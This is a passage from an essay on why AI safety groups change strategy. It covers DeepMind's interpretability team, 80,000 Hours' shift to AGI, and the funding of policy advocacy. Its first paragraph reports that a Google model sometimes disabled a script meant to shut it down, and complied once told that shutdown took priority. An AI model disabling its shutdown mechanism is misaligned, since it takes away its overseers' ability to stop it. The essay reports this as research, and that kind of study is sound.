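The team changed its routines as well as its goal. It now tries to find out within two weeks whether an idea is promising, and it starts with the simplest method. When one of Google's models sometimes disabled a script that would shut it down, the researchers read its written reasoning before trying anything more elaborate. The model appeared confused about whether to finish its task or allow the shutdown. When they told it that shutdown took priority, it always complied. A team that had only relabelled its old work would probably have started with a sparse autoencoder.

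### Why the team could move

The team chose new problems that suited its existing skills in working with a model's activations and testing competing explanations, so switching was probably much easier for it than for MIRI. This may explain why the team found new work so quickly. MIRI had rejected its own research and nearly everyone else's, so it had no related work to move to.

Some attachment to the old work remained. Google DeepMind admitted that interpretability researchers, including its own, have a strong bias towards exciting and elaborate techniques, and that members of the team disagreed about how much curiosity-driven research to keep. *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing* describes this bias in research on sparse autoencoders (SAEs). The researchers "really wanted SAEs to win" and repeatedly found promising results, which disappeared when they tried hard to find a good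 simple method for comparison. They could correct for the bias this way while still caring about the outcome.

The team had no grant that tied it to sparse autoencoders, but it worked for Google. In its announcement, the team asks whether it changed direction to prove itself useful to Google, and answers that it has a great deal of autonomy. Employees would be unlikely to publish any other answer. It is more reassuring that researchers outside the big AI companies, such as Buck Shlegeris and Jacob Steinhardt, had argued for a broadly similar approach. MIRI changed course while relying on donors, so comparing the two groups can't show how much donors matter.

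Concern for its reputation did not stop the team either. Wiblin, who interviewed Neel Nanda, calls him one of the founding figures of the field and reports his view that its most ambitious vision is "probably dead". The March results helped the team's standing somewhat. LessWrong featured the post, with praise for its reporting of negative results and its careful conclusions. This fits the earlier suggestion that people respect a reversal more when they can see the evidence for it. Anyone could inspect the team's test scores, whereas a director who revises her AGI timeline can offer little except an argument.

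### Researchers who disagreed

One reader of the March post thought the test favoured the linear probe. It measured how well both methods found a concept that people had defined, and a linear probe trained on good labels is close to the ideal tool for that. The model might represent harm slightly differently from how people define it, and a sparse autoencoder that captured the model's version correctly would score lower as a result. The reader suggested testing whether the method could predict what the model would do next.

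Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher, accepted the results but had less reason to change his plans. He thought many people had valued sparse autoencoders as a step towards a complete and accurate account of a model, and that those people should revise their views considerably. He had always treated the autoencoders as a rough tool for grouping patterns. He thought interpretability was mostly valuable for overseeing a model's thinking where nobody has the data to isolate the part that matters, and the test did not measure that.

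Marks's position shows why two groups can reasonably respond differently to the same bad result. Their theories of change may depend on different properties of the same method. Some researchers who kept working on sparse autoencoders after March 2025 did so for considered reasons rather than out of inertia. The DeepMind team itself announced Gemma Scope 2, a new set of interpretability tools for outside researchers that included sparse autoencoders, three weeks after its December essay.

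Leo Gao defended the goal the team had abandoned. In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, published four days after the team's essay, he wrote that the field was far from dead. Researchers were finding simpler and more accurate descriptions of how parts of a network work, and he argued that real understanding makes it much easier to tell what is going on. *Scalable End-to-End Interpretability*, another reply from the same month, argued that both sides were right about something important but had also missed something.

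One reader objected at greater length in the comments on the December essay, arguing that the most important discoveries come from curiosity and that nobody can write a theory of change for them in advance. The reader said Newton could hardly have explained how mechanics would change the world before inventing it, and would have done worse if he had considered only plans likely to work within ten years. The reader also had the impression that much of AI safety had given up on solving alignment. Another reader replied that most progress comes from modest, incremental approaches, and that many people sincerely expect these to reduce the risk a great deal.

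The team had partly conceded the point about curiosity. It agreed that some of the field should do open-ended science, but thought too many researchers already preferred it. That argument is about how the field divides its work, as was the earlier example of ten groups choosing between quick and slow projects. The team admitted that it was hard to tell how many people were really pursuing complete reverse-engineering, so it could not be sure that its own move away from that work improved the balance.

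### Why published pivots mislead

MIRI and the DeepMind team are poor guides to how often groups change course, because groups that change have more reason to write about it than groups that carry on as before. Suppose 100 groups discover that their main work is failing, and 40 of them change course. Half of those 40 publish an account of the change, but only 3 of the other 60 explain why they stayed. A reader will then find 23 accounts, of which 20 (87%) describe a change, although only 40% of the groups changed course.

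The groups that publicly explain such changes are also unusual. MIRI had made a principle of dropping failed strategies, and the DeepMind team tells other researchers to look for evidence that could prove them wrong. Both had enough money to survive a mistake, and both wrote for forums where admitting one can raise a writer's standing. A training charity that reports mainly to a cautious donor may have none of these advantages. If it replaces its programme, or closes while trying to, it may leave no public explanation.

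Published reasons are also biased because they are written after the decision, usually by the people who won the argument. MIRI printed one colleague's dissent, which is rare, but its update included no account from the staff who left in 2020. Accounts like these may also exaggerate the role of evidence, since "the experiments failed" reflects better on everyone than "our main donor lost interest".

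A fairer sample would start from a list drawn up before anyone knew which groups would change, such as every organization that received an AI safety grant in 2020. An investigator could use archived websites, job advertisements and tax filings to establish what each group did in 2020 and what it does now, and interview former staff of those that closed. MIRI's case shows how much timing matters. It stopped sending its newsletter in July 2022 and did not resume until early 2024, so an investigator who looked at the end of 2022 would have found a group with about $20 million, a failed programme and no new plan.

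## 80,000 Hours and the cost of changing a public identity

In March 2025, the nonprofit careers adviser 80,000 Hours announced that it would concentrate its new work on AGI. It left its articles on other problems online, so an investigator relying on archived websites could easily miss how much it has changed. MIRI and the DeepMind team mainly had to explain themselves to people who followed their research, while 80,000 Hours had a much larger public, many of whom valued it for covering a range of causes.

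80,000 Hours is named after the number of working hours in a typical career. It is part of effective altruism, a movement of people who try to do as much good as possible with their time and money. It publishes articles and a podcast, advises people one to one and runs a job board. Its website had 6.6 million visits in 2024. The site covered careers in global health, animal welfare and preventing nuclear war, although the organization had ranked risks from AI as the most pressing problem since 2016.

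### What changed and what stayed

Niel Bowerman, the chief executive of 80,000 Hours, wrote in *80,000 Hours is shifting its strategic approach to focus more on AGI* (2025) that AGI by 2030 was plausible, much sooner than most of the staff would have predicted five years earlier. He also argued that people still had a chance to influence AGI before laws and norms were in place. In the comments, he explained that the staff mostly used a Google DeepMind definition of AGI. The announcement had instead cited a Metaculus question, mainly to show how far forecasts had moved, and he accepted that the question was a mediocre proxy.

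For 2025, 80,000 Hours planned to study AI risks in more depth, explain how people could help, and connect them with suitable jobs. It also wanted to work faster and automate more. It would do almost no new research on careers unrelated to AI. It would still list other jobs on its job board but hold them to a higher standard. It would keep its existing articles and recordings online and go ahead with a book version of its general career guide.

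The change was larger for some teams than for others. Advisers already gave priority to people interested in AI, so for them it was mostly a change of emphasis. For the podcast it was a pivot, because only about 12 of the 38 main episodes in 2024 had focused on AI, and the team now expected about 80% to do so over the next two years. The teams differed partly because covering other causes takes more time away from AI work for some than for others. Listing a global health job takes little time away from listing AI jobs, but an article on malaria can take a month that the writer could have spent on AI.

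### Two years between belief and practice

In 2016, 80,000 Hours could have expected AGI in 2060 and still ranked AI first because the possible harm was so great, so that ranking alone wouldn't show that it had short timelines. The first clear sign that its timelines had changed comes from 2023, when it restarted a headhunting service that gives employers lists of promising candidates. It had paused the service in January 2021, when early data suggested that advising was more cost-effective and the team was running too many programmes for its size. 80,000 Hours says it restarted the service because it knew more possible candidates, there were more relevant jobs, and its staff thought transformative AI was more likely to come soon, which favoured programmes with quick results.

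The podcast and website took longer to change. In September 2023, 80,000 Hours (2023) released a compilation of ten old AI episodes, but the main podcast still covered a broad range of topics. In October 2024, the website published new rankings of factory farming, climate change and other problems. One reader thought the rankings had raised the standing of causes unrelated to AI, and was confused when the announcement five months later lowered it. Someone on the podcast team later accepted that the 2024 episodes hadn't matched the urgency the staff felt about AI.

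The podcast therefore changed about two years after the headhunting service. If staff already thought in 2023 that AGI might come by 2030, the delay used up more than a quarter of the remaining time. This case fits the conditions for inertia better than MIRI's does, because the timeline had shortened and the staff say the podcast should have changed in response. It is less clear whether the organization could have changed sooner.

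80,000 Hours says that changes in leadership made it harder to plan ambitiously, and that it developed the new focus once it had a stable leader. 80,000 Hours (2022) announced that its chief executive was handing over to Howie Lempel after ten years in the job. When FTX collapsed in November 2022, Lempel left to run the parent charity temporarily and Brenton Mayer filled in for him. Lempel decided in October 2023 not to come back. Wiblin (2024) reported Bowerman's appointment in January 2024 in *Announcing Niel Bowerman as the next CEO of 80,000 Hours*.

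That may account for 2023, but another fourteen months passed between Bowerman's appointment and the announcement. A staff member wrote that 80,000 Hours had been talking about the issue for more than a year, so much of this time may have gone into making the decision. Bowerman had ties to the old strategy. He had worked at 80,000 Hours for six years, and it credits him with an early article on careers in US AI policy, from January 2019. But he had not been in charge when the organization adopted that strategy, so the case fits the theory that successors change course more easily. It fits equally well with the idea that interim leaders lack the authority to make large changes.

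Fear of admitting a mistake probably played little part. 80,000 Hours' *Our mistakes* publicly lists errors going back to 2012, so the staff were used to admitting them. Bowerman also presented the change as a response to new events, so he did not have to call the old strategy wrong. He came closest to doing so when he thanked people who had asked whether the earlier plans fitted the staff's beliefs about timelines.

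### Lost trust and lost newcomers

Readers of the 80,000 Hours announcement on the Effective Altruism Forum raised many objections, some from people who agreed that AI was the most important problem. An organizer of a student group at the University of Chicago wrote that the group had been sending new members to 80,000 Hours for advice on all kinds of careers. The organizers were already uneasy because the advice leaned towards AI, and they would now probably send people elsewhere. Another reader said such referrals had come to feel like a bait and switch. A third thought the announcement was an improvement, since people could now decide for themselves whether they wanted this advice.

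If the advice already favored AI, the announcement mostly revealed an earlier loss of neutrality. Some of the trust that 80,000 Hours lost was based on an outdated view of the organization. Losing that trust still matters, because a student who never applies also misses the general career advice. Staff suggested that organizers offer students several advisers to choose from and warn them about the focus on AI.

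Other critics worried about people who come to AI safety through another cause. In a 2024 survey of the effective altruism movement, 59% of respondents named 80,000 Hours as important for getting them involved, more than named anything else. One commenter found the site while looking for ways to do good in his career, and was quite sure he would have skipped a site about AI. He later came to see existential risk as a top priority, gave the largest share of one year's donations to AI work, and managed the French translation of the career guide.

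A staff member called the likely loss of newcomers "definitely a hit", but thought the change was worth it overall. Others hoped that urgency would attract new people, including older professionals whom the earlier message had not reached. If the narrower focus put off 30% of newcomers, the rest would have to be about 43% more likely to take up AI safety work for the total to stay the same. That is possible if most earlier readers went into other causes, but less likely if many of them were already moving towards AI.

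Critics also complained about how 80,000 Hours handled the announcement. One user, new to the movement, had seen no consultation or warning, and argued that notice would have given other advisers time to prepare. Probably Good, a smaller careers adviser that covers several causes, was the obvious candidate to fill the gap. 80,000 Hours staff replied that they had published the strategy partly so that others could coordinate with it. But 80,000 Hours could have begun changing its own work while it warned others, so a few months' notice need not have delayed it much.

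The staff expressed the most regret over a complaint about tone. A reader sceptical of the focus on AI said the post barely recognized that it would hurt people working on other causes. Bowerman replied that he wished he had done more to soften this and that he was grateful for their work. The reader thanked him and said the reply made a big difference, although he still disagreed with the decision. This resembles the experiments in which observers thought less of people who abandoned a commitment. Bowerman had explained the forecast openly, but many readers objected more to the broken relationship than to the forecast.

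### If AI stalls

Another reader asked what would happen to the organization's credibility if AI became impressive but levelled off before it was transformative. Arden Koehler, who runs the website team, agreed this was a worry. She said 80,000 Hours would be open about its uncertainty, and that slow progress would be bad for its reputation but probably good for the world. A colleague expected that many of them would then have to admit they had been wrong, but did not want to hide their beliefs to protect their reputation.

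One commenter thought this fear had been "implicitly holding back" a lot of the movement's focus on AI, and wondered why people rarely mention the reputation an organization would gain by being right. This is only an impression, and groups that kept quiet for this reason would probably not say so. But the fear could affect decisions even if both outcomes are equally likely. People can hold the failed bet against 80,000 Hours for decades if AI stalls, but the group will have little time to benefit from having been right if AGI arrives in 2030. A director who cares about her group's reputation therefore has more reason to wait than she would based on the probabilities alone.

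### The proposal for a separate brand

Several readers wanted 80,000 Hours to put its AI work under a new name and keep at least a small version of the old service. One said that no newcomer could quickly replace the site's thirteen years of work, its prominence in search results and the trust it had earned. Koehler replied that the team was still considering a second website, perhaps called "10,000 Hours", though she leaned weakly towards changing the existing one instead. A new site would take time to build, and readers of the existing one would still not learn about what the staff saw as the world's most urgent problem.

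One commenter argued that the movement needs one adviser covering all causes, and that 80,000 Hours was the best candidate. Another made the same argument for an adviser on AI risk, and concluded that the choice depends on which gap another organization could fill more easily. A careers adviser for global health can take five years to get established and still give advice in time to matter, but an AI adviser that starts in 2025 and believes in short timelines cannot.

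The organization's own experience soon weakened the argument that a new brand would need years to find an audience. In July 2025, 80,000 Hours launched AI in Context, a separate YouTube channel, with a 34-minute film about the *AI 2027* scenario. By September, the channel had over 150,000 subscribers, more than three times as many as the main 80,000 Hours channel. However, a popular film is easier to spread than a careers website, and the channel had the support of 80,000 Hours staff.

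### Two meanings of neutral

80,000 Hours did not need to change its formal mission. 80,000 Hours (2026) says it exists to provide free research, information and support "to help people find high-impact careers". Its vision is to get more talented people working on the world's most pressing problems. Neither statement mentions a specific cause, so both fit a website about AI as well as they fit one that also covered malaria and factory farming.

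The public image was harder to change because it consisted of other people's expectations. Bowerman wrote that getting people into effective altruism was not the organization's purpose. A critic answered that it still played an enormous role in doing so. Student groups had built their courses around that role, and they still had to find a replacement after the wording on the site changed.

Much of the dispute came from two meanings of neutrality between causes. The staff took it to mean being willing to choose whichever cause did the most good, while many users took it to mean presenting several causes fairly and letting them choose. An adviser that comes to think one cause is far more important than the rest can't be neutral in both senses.

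Staff identity does not seem to have been much of an obstacle to the change at 80,000 Hours, partly because staff saw themselves as people who follow the evidence about causes. A podcast host who had loved covering invertebrate welfare and global health was very sad to cover them less, but supported the decision. MIRI had tried to keep any particular strategy out of its identity, and 80,000 Hours seems to have managed something similar internally, but neither approach lets a group control how outsiders see it.

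### Old articles and the way back

Leaving the old articles online takes little effort, and readers who find them outside effective altruism can keep using them much as before, at least until the articles are out of date. One student organizer, for example, had met someone who knew the career guide because a professor with no connection to effective altruism had assigned it.

The articles would help 80,000 Hours return to its old strategy less than they seem to. If AI stalls in 2030, an article on global health careers from 2024 will be six years old, and 80,000 Hours will have done little research on the subject for most of that time. It would need staff who know the field and employers who remember the organization. The job board would help more with a return because it maintains some contact with employers in other fields, though it now relies more on outside evaluators to find jobs in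 those fields.

Older material on the 80,000 Hours website also makes the change harder to see. By November 2026, the site's menu gave "AI careers" a prominent place and listed AI-focused careers before the others. But it still included factory farming, global health and climate change among its "core problems", alongside loss of control over AI. A reader arriving from a search engine might not realize that the staff had mostly stopped writing about the first three. The share of new episodes and articles devoted to AI is a better measure of the organization's strategy than the material it keeps online.

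As a firmer way to keep the option open, a commenter proposed that 80,000 Hours commit in advance to returning to a broad focus if, say, AI investment fell below a set amount or models had not passed a chosen benchmark by 2030. In its announcement, 80,000 Hours had promised to identify signs that the strategy was going wrong, while setting a "reasonably high threshold" for changing it. The 2026 strategy gives no figures, but says the organization would change course if it no longer thought AI was the most pressing problem.

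Longer timelines alone might not meet that condition, since AI was already at the top of the ranking in 2016. The organization's forecast has moved later since the announcement. Until January 2026, 80,000 Hours' *We’re shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI* referred to AGI by 2030. It now says "within the next decade", and a footnote puts more probability on 2030–2035 than on an earlier date, with less than half on either. The strategy stayed the same, which is reasonable if the shorter timeline only made an existing priority more urgent. But then a commitment based on dates would have to specify what the organization would do if AI became less urgent but was still its top problem.

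The public statements of 80,000 Hours are a poor record of how its timelines have changed. In its May 2026 strategy document, the organization expects AI to be able to do the most economically valuable mental work "likely by 2040", and potentially much sooner. A footnote explains that the date is deliberately conservative, to keep the page from going out of date, and is not the organization's current forecast. Someone who compared only the headline dates could think that 80,000 Hours had lengthened its timeline by ten years.

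### Growth since the change

The organization has grown since March 2025. Koehler (2026), in *80,000 Hours is hiring a lot right now come join us*, reported 50 staff and eight open positions, compared with the equivalent of about 37 full-time staff and contractors in 2024. It became independent of its parent charity on 1 April 2025, twelve days after the announcement, but it had made that plan public in December 2023. In its September 2025 review, it said it was not currently raising money, so a sudden loss of donors seems unlikely. It did not say there whether any donor had wanted the change.

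By then, people had spent more than twice as much time on 80,000 Hours' content in 2025 as in all of 2024. Most of the increase came from video. The podcast had moved to video in late 2024, a few months before the new strategy, so its growth can't be credited to AI as a subject. 80,000 Hours also suspects that people on YouTube are less engaged than its other listeners. It had recently learned to be careful with audience figures. It had spent $4.8 million on advertising over two and a half years before an analysis found that the ads weren't attracting its most promising users cheaply enough, and it cut its marketing budget by about two thirds.

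The headhunting service is closer to the new strategy's goal. A search used to take staff between two and five hours, and automation cut that to as little as five minutes. The team completed 100 searches in the second quarter of 2025, against a previous record of 47, but did not yet know whether the automated lists were as good. By September it had counted 15 cases that year of someone taking a job that would otherwise probably have gone unfilled. According to the review, its brevity makes it more positive than a longer one would have been, and it contains no comparable count of people who turned away because of the focus on AI.

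The 2024 survey gives a baseline for that loss. In a later survey, researchers could ask people who joined the movement after March 2025 the same question and record how many went on to work in AI safety. If far fewer than 59% named 80,000 Hours, and no more of them moved into AI safety than before, that would support the readers who wanted a separate brand.

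## Policy and advocacy groups

80,000 Hours could change most of its work by changing what its own staff wrote and recorded, but a policy group's work achieves little unless officials or companies act on it. If they stop listening, the group's strategy can go out of date even though its timeline hasn't changed. In 2025 and 2026, several critics argued that this had happened to much of the policy work in AI safety. Others blamed funders for paying for research instead of lobbying.

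### The approach of 2023 and 2024

*Have we already lost?* (2026), a series of LessWrong posts, describes the field's plan as the author understood it in mid-2024. AI companies would gain time by promising to test their models and to halt development if the tests found dangerous abilities. They would also build AI systems good enough to double or triple the speed of research, but weak enough for people to control with makeshift methods. Researchers would then use these systems to work out how to make far more powerful AI safe. The author thinks this last step received the least effort and that many people hoped to improvise it.

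Model testing was central to the plan, since a promise to stop at a dangerous ability has no effect unless someone tests for that ability. Test results could also help persuade politicians. Many people hoped Anthropic would be a place to do technical research, set an example with voluntary commitments and gain some influence over the industry.

Policy groups relied on expertise in their dealings with governments too. In *AI Safety Policy Can't Go On Like This*, Leicht describes how independent experts gave reliable information, along with warnings about the risks, to senior politicians who knew they understood little about AI. The best-known success was with Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, whose government set up an AI safety institute and held the first AI Safety Summit.

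The 2024 plan already assumed that people lacked both the time and the ability to solve alignment without help from AI, and that halting AI development was not politically feasible for the moment. It therefore did not depend on long timelines, and a group that still followed it in 2025 was not simply acting on an old forecast.

Parts of the field never followed the 2024 plan. PauseAI, for instance, wanted a halt all along. One reader of the series called the plan "the Constellation Plan", after a shared office in Berkeley used by many AI safety researchers. The reader said that Lightcone, the nonprofit behind LessWrong, had put much of its effort into making sure people could also pursue other plans. If the 2024 plan has failed, that is little evidence about groups that never adopted it.

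### Politics and timelines

In January 2025, one critic listed seven recent developments that together made many AI governance strategies obsolete. Shorter timelines were only one of them. The others included Donald Trump's return to the presidency, the Chinese company DeepSeek's success with cheap models, and the near absence of extinction risk from mainstream discussion of AI. The critic wanted people to discount any plan that needed several years and to put more effort into public communication and into proposals that Republicans might support.

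Leicht blames politics almost entirely. By 2025, many politicians thought they understood AI, so they had less use for expert help. The experts had also acquired reputations, and an aide could look up which side one had taken on SB 1047, a bitterly contested AI safety bill in California. Republicans associated AI safety with the Biden administration, while Democrats showed little interest in defending it. Polls found support for regulation, but few voters ranked the issue among their priorities.

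Leicht compares the field with Intel in 1985. The company was losing the market for memory chips, which it had seen as its natural business, and Andy Grove moved it to processors. Policy groups can see governments turning away, much as Intel could see its sales falling, so the experiments on escalation of commitment fit them better than they fit groups whose only warning is a changed forecast.

Intel already made processors when it stopped making memory chips, but Leicht leaves the search for a replacement strategy to a later post and focuses on two mistakes to avoid. One is to rename AI safety "AI security" while asking for the same laws. The other is to accept small victories, such as state laws, that would tie the movement to unpopular rules and make a real change of direction harder later.

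He also suggests why groups might find it hard to change. The effective altruism movement decided early to appeal to elites, and its organizations chose structures, leaders and ways of speaking that suited this strategy. These don't transfer easily to mass politics. If he is right, the groups have what Leonard-Barton called a core rigidity, and changing their slogans would do little to fix it.

The second part of *Have we already lost?* reports that company commitments have also been disappointing. Most other companies adopted weaker policies than Anthropic's, and Anthropic later loosened its own. The author helped write the original proposal for such policies and now calls their 2024 view naive, so fear of admitting a mistake did not keep this person silent. The post also cites the Trump administration's open opposition to AI safety and faster progress in AI, which makes it impossible to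 rule out nearly full automation of coding by 2028.

Asking whether each problem would have arisen anyway, with AGI still decades off, helps separate politics from timelines:

| Part of the approach | What critics think went wrong | Would it have gone wrong with AGI decades away? |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary company commitments | Other companies promised less, and Anthropic loosened its policy | Probably |
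| Neutral expert advice | Politicians felt informed, and experts had taken sides | Yes |
| Cooperation with the US government | The new administration opposed AI safety | Yes, but groups could have waited for the next one |
| Plans that take many years | Too little time remained | No |

Timelines alone explain only the last row of the table, but they make the problem in the third row much worse. Suppose a group thinks there is a 50% chance that a friendlier administration will take office in January 2029. If it expects AGI in the 2040s, it can keep its staff and contacts and wait. If it thinks there is only a 25% chance that AGI will arrive after that date, waiting has about a one in eight chance of working.

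Short timelines may also have contributed to the political trouble. Before 2025, some advocates worked with the Biden administration on an executive order about AI because they did not expect Congress to act soon. A reader told Jason Green-Lowe, the director of a lobbying group, that an order is appealing when time seems short. Green-Lowe thought the order would have reduced the risk only slightly, and that going around Congress had made it harder to pass stronger laws. The reader still thought the order had been useful, since a company that must report its bad test results has a reason to avoid bad results. If Green-Lowe is right, a group that responds to a shorter timeline by taking the quickest route can lose the allies it needs for the next step.

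### The case for paying for advocacy

Green-Lowe's group, the Center for AI Policy (CAIP), lobbied Congress for binding rules. Its most ambitious proposal was a licensing system in which independent auditors would evaluate AI models. In 2025, Green-Lowe announced that the usual donors had declined to keep funding CAIP and that it would close within 30 days unless it found money. It has since shut down.

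His appeal was the first of seven posts, collected as *An Activist View of AI Governance*. He estimated that the United States had at least three AI governance researchers for every advocate, and argued that the ratio should be reversed. In his view, researchers had already produced more good proposals than anyone was presenting to politicians, and only political pressure could give AI companies a reason to follow them.

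Green-Lowe (2025), in *Shift Resources to Advocacy Now*, argued that there was no time to do more research before starting advocacy. Even a bill with strong support from both parties would probably take Congress six to nine months, and an agency would then have to hire staff, write rules and give companies time to comply. He estimated that such a bill, if introduced in May 2025, could have an effect by October 2027. Because that support did not yet exist, advocates might need three years to build it, which would move the date to 2030.

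This schedule favors advocacy over research that is useful only once an advocate takes it up, because such research adds another slow step. But very short timelines undermine advocacy too. The same 29 months, counted from November 2026, end in April 2029, long after the date by which Lifland and colleagues expect a superhuman AI researcher. A group that accepts their forecast might do better to press companies directly than to campaign for a federal law. Green-Lowe also argues that, whenever AGI arrives, governments have to act quickly, while AI companies are still weak enough to regulate.

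He also argues that waiting would not make advocates any better, because people learn to lobby by lobbying. Researchers do not find out which senators care about whistleblowers by writing reports, and the reports do not give congressional aides a reason to return a researcher's calls. If so, switching from research to advocacy takes about as much effort whenever a group does it, but a later switch leaves less time to benefit.

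### Why funders might prefer research

Green-Lowe attributes the funders' preference to expertise and identity. Most of their staff come from research, he argues, so they understand research proposals better and feel more comfortable supporting them. To test this, he looked up the people who seemed to work on AI safety grants at five large funders. He found one definite expert in political advocacy, five borderline cases, ten people with a little political experience and fifteen with mainly academic backgrounds. He counted each borderline case as half an expert and each person with a little experience as 15% of one, which gave him about 5 experts and 19 researchers.

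The weights are arbitrary, but even if all five borderline cases were counted as full experts, researchers would still outnumber experts by more than two to one. However, the staff count does not show why the funders chose their grants, because a funder with sound reasons to support research would also hire people who could judge it. Green-Lowe also classified the staff himself, after most of these funders had turned his group down.

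Funders that have since hired people with political experience offer a better test of Green-Lowe's explanation. *The Center for AI Policy Has Shut Down*, an account by a former CAIP employee, mentions several such hires and singles out a recruitment round at Longview Philanthropy. If these funders start giving more to advocacy while others do not, the explanation will look stronger.

The former employee roughly estimated that 2.5% of AI safety funding, or about $20 million out of $800 million a year, went to direct advocacy. Many grants are private, however, and the employee's 90% confidence interval ran from 1% to 15%. The top of that range would be $120 million a year.

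One argument for caution applies whatever the funders' backgrounds. A clumsy campaign can turn a political party against AI safety or leave the country with a bad law that Congress never repeals, while a useless research paper only wastes money. Leicht worried that if even California would not enact a fairly modest AI safety bill, politicians elsewhere might think the case for one was weak. Green-Lowe replied that a serious bill would meet opposition whenever anyone introduced it. Meta, OpenAI, Alphabet and Amazon had 299 federal lobbyists between them in 2024, so such a bill would not have escaped their notice. Green-Lowe also thought advocates could learn to avoid partisanship with an average of four hours' training, and that they should endorse only bills with sponsors from both parties.

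Green-Lowe's reply deals better with the companies than with the parties. A company objects to a bill because of what the bill would require of it, so advocates gain little by waiting. But a party may object because of who proposed the bill, in which case the choice of allies and timing can make a difference. His own criticism of the Biden order depends on this possibility.

Some funders may have had doubts about CAIP in particular. Its staff held more than 400 meetings with congressional aides in two years, and three offices accepted its changes to draft bills. But according to the former employee, nobody really knows how much good this did. CAIP had hired too quickly, put people in jobs that did not suit them and lacked technical expertise. Two founding members left early. People familiar with the funders told the employee that these problems mattered more than any general reluctance to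 fund advocacy. Other advocacy groups did find money, including Americans for Responsible Innovation, which received large grants from Open Philanthropy.

A reader of Green-Lowe's appeal similarly argued that when every well-informed funder has declined, outsiders should suspect a good reason that nobody wants to publish. Green-Lowe answered that he would have accepted specific criticism, but that the funders had told him only that other opportunities seemed more valuable. Without more detail, outsiders cannot tell whether the funders judged one group soundly or are prejudiced against a whole kind of work, and they are more likely to guess. In *lukeprog's quick takes*, a member of Open Philanthropy's staff wrote that misconceptions about what the organisation funds in AI, and why, were becoming more common.

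CAIP's closure is therefore weak evidence that funders were unwilling to change strategy. They may have expected AGI sooner than before and still thought CAIP was a poor way to prepare for it. The Survival and Flourishing Fund had supported CAIP and other advocacy groups, so at least one large funder did not share the supposed aversion to advocacy.

### What charities and foundations may spend on lobbying

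Some of the apparent reluctance to lobby is a matter of law. Most AI safety nonprofits in the United States are 501(c)(3) charities, and by default lobbying must not form a "substantial part" of what such a charity does. Venable's *Lobbying* (2026), a law firm's guide, calls this test vague. Charities other than churches and private foundations can replace it with a formula by making what lawyers call the 501(h) election. The formula sets a limit based on how much the charity spends on its charitable purposes in a year. The table follows the IRS's *Measuring lobbying activity* and the Minnesota Council of Nonprofits' *Nonprofit Lobbying and the 501(h) Election*:

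| Yearly spending on charitable purposes | Limit on lobbying |
|---|---|
| Up to $500,000 | 20% of spending |
| $500,000 to $1 million | $100,000 plus 15% of the amount above $500,000 |
| $1 million to $1.5 million | $175,000 plus 10% of the amount above $1 million |
| $1.5 million to $17 million | $225,000 plus 5% of the amount above $1.5 million |
| More than $17 million | $1 million |

A charity that spends $2 million a year may therefore spend $225,000 plus 5% of $500,000, or $250,000, on lobbying, which is 12.5% of its budget. The formula favours small groups. A charity that spends $17 million a year may spend only $1 million on lobbying, or less than 6% of its budget, while ten unconnected charities that spend $1.7 million each could spend a total of $2.35 million.

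A charity that exceeds its lobbying limit pays a tax, and according to USLegal it may lose its tax exemption if it goes more than 50% over the limit across four years. Lobbying includes both contacting legislators directly and urging the public to contact them. A general briefing on what new AI systems can do would normally not count as lobbying if it doesn't concern legislation.

Private foundations, which typically get their money from one family or company, face a stricter rule. Under the Treasury regulation *26 CFR 1.501(h)-1*, a foundation owes tax on anything it spends on lobbying. In practice, it cannot give a charity money to promote a particular bill. But a charity that receives an unrestricted grant can normally still lobby within its own limit.

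A group that wants to lobby without a limit can register as a 501(c)(4) organization instead, but its donors get no tax deduction. A donor who pays tax at 35% can give a charity about $154,000 for the same after-tax cost as giving $100,000 to a lobbying group, so the lobbying group would have to achieve about 54% more per dollar to be the better choice. Many people find these rules confusing. The AI publication Transformer changed an article after a reader pointed out a mistake about which political gifts are deductible, and the reader then pointed out that the new version was still wrong.

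The former CAIP employee had also heard, but not confirmed, that foundations often cannot give to 501(c)(4) groups at all. The law does not stop every large funder, though. Open Philanthropy's grants to Americans for Responsible Innovation supported the group's 501(c)(4) work as well as its charitable work. Such grants may be unusual. In comments on *Stop donating to AI safety research*, a reader named several policy groups that had received more than $1 million from Coefficient Giving in 2025, and another replied that all of them seemed to be 501(c)(3) charities.

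The law can explain why a research charity does not become a lobbying group, but not why it would do no lobbying at all. MIRI, which has cited its charitable status as a limit on its work in Washington, spent $5.4 million in 2022. The 501(h) formula would allow a charity with that budget about $420,000 of lobbying. A charity that holds back because the default test is vague can remove most of the doubt by making the 501(h) election.

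An investigator could measure how much the law matters by comparing the lobbying expenses that AI safety charities report in their tax filings with the limits in the table. If the charities spend close to their limits, the law is probably limiting their lobbying, but if a group spends $20,000 when it is allowed $250,000, something other than the law is limiting it. No published comparison of this kind seems to exist.

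### Political will as the bottleneck

In July 2026, *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* made a broader case for advocacy, citing the summit survey in which the field's leaders ranked advocacy first. It argues that companies already neglect cheap and well-known safety measures, so more research would mostly add to the measures that go unused. The author guesses that most of the world's 100 to 1,000 most influential policymakers have never had a serious conversation about catastrophic risks from AI. One of the 1,534 written submissions to a United Nations dialogue on AI mentioned "takeover".

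The essay relies partly on estimates by the researcher Ryan Greenblatt. He put the risk of an AI takeover at about 45% in a scenario with little political will and about 7% in one with a lot, a reduction of 84%. He has since revised the estimates and now expects a smaller reduction.

These figures describe what political will could achieve if it existed, but a donor also needs to know how much of it an advocate can create. On Greenblatt's original figures, a campaign that raised the chance of moving from the worse scenario to the better one by one percentage point would lower the risk of takeover by 0.38 percentage points. A research project that cut the risk in the worse scenario from 45% to 44.5% would do slightly more. Nobody has good estimates of either effect, so the gap between the scenarios is not enough to decide where the next dollar should go. One reader also doubted that existing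 safety practices would be enough even if every company followed them. The author runs a think tank that does this kind of outreach and advises readers to discount the argument for that reason.

In *The Spectre haunting the “AI Safety” Community*, Alfour (2026) argues that most lawmakers have never heard the case that AI poses a risk of extinction. He thinks most policy groups act as if lawmakers had heard it and needed careful persuading, and so worry too much about seeming respectable. He devised a plan for the advocacy group ControlAI to speak to lawmakers directly about the risk. Worrying about respectability would have made sense in 2023, when experts gained access by appearing neutral. If Leicht is right that politicians no longer see experts as neutral, groups that still speak cautiously are making their message less clear and gaining little from it.

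Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* argues that the movement sounded the alarm before it had built a coalition broad enough to turn people's fear into political action. A group that accepts this criticism would recruit allies first, while one that accepts Alfour's would start with lawmakers. Either group could justify abandoning the old approach without a new forecast.

### Changes in staff and money

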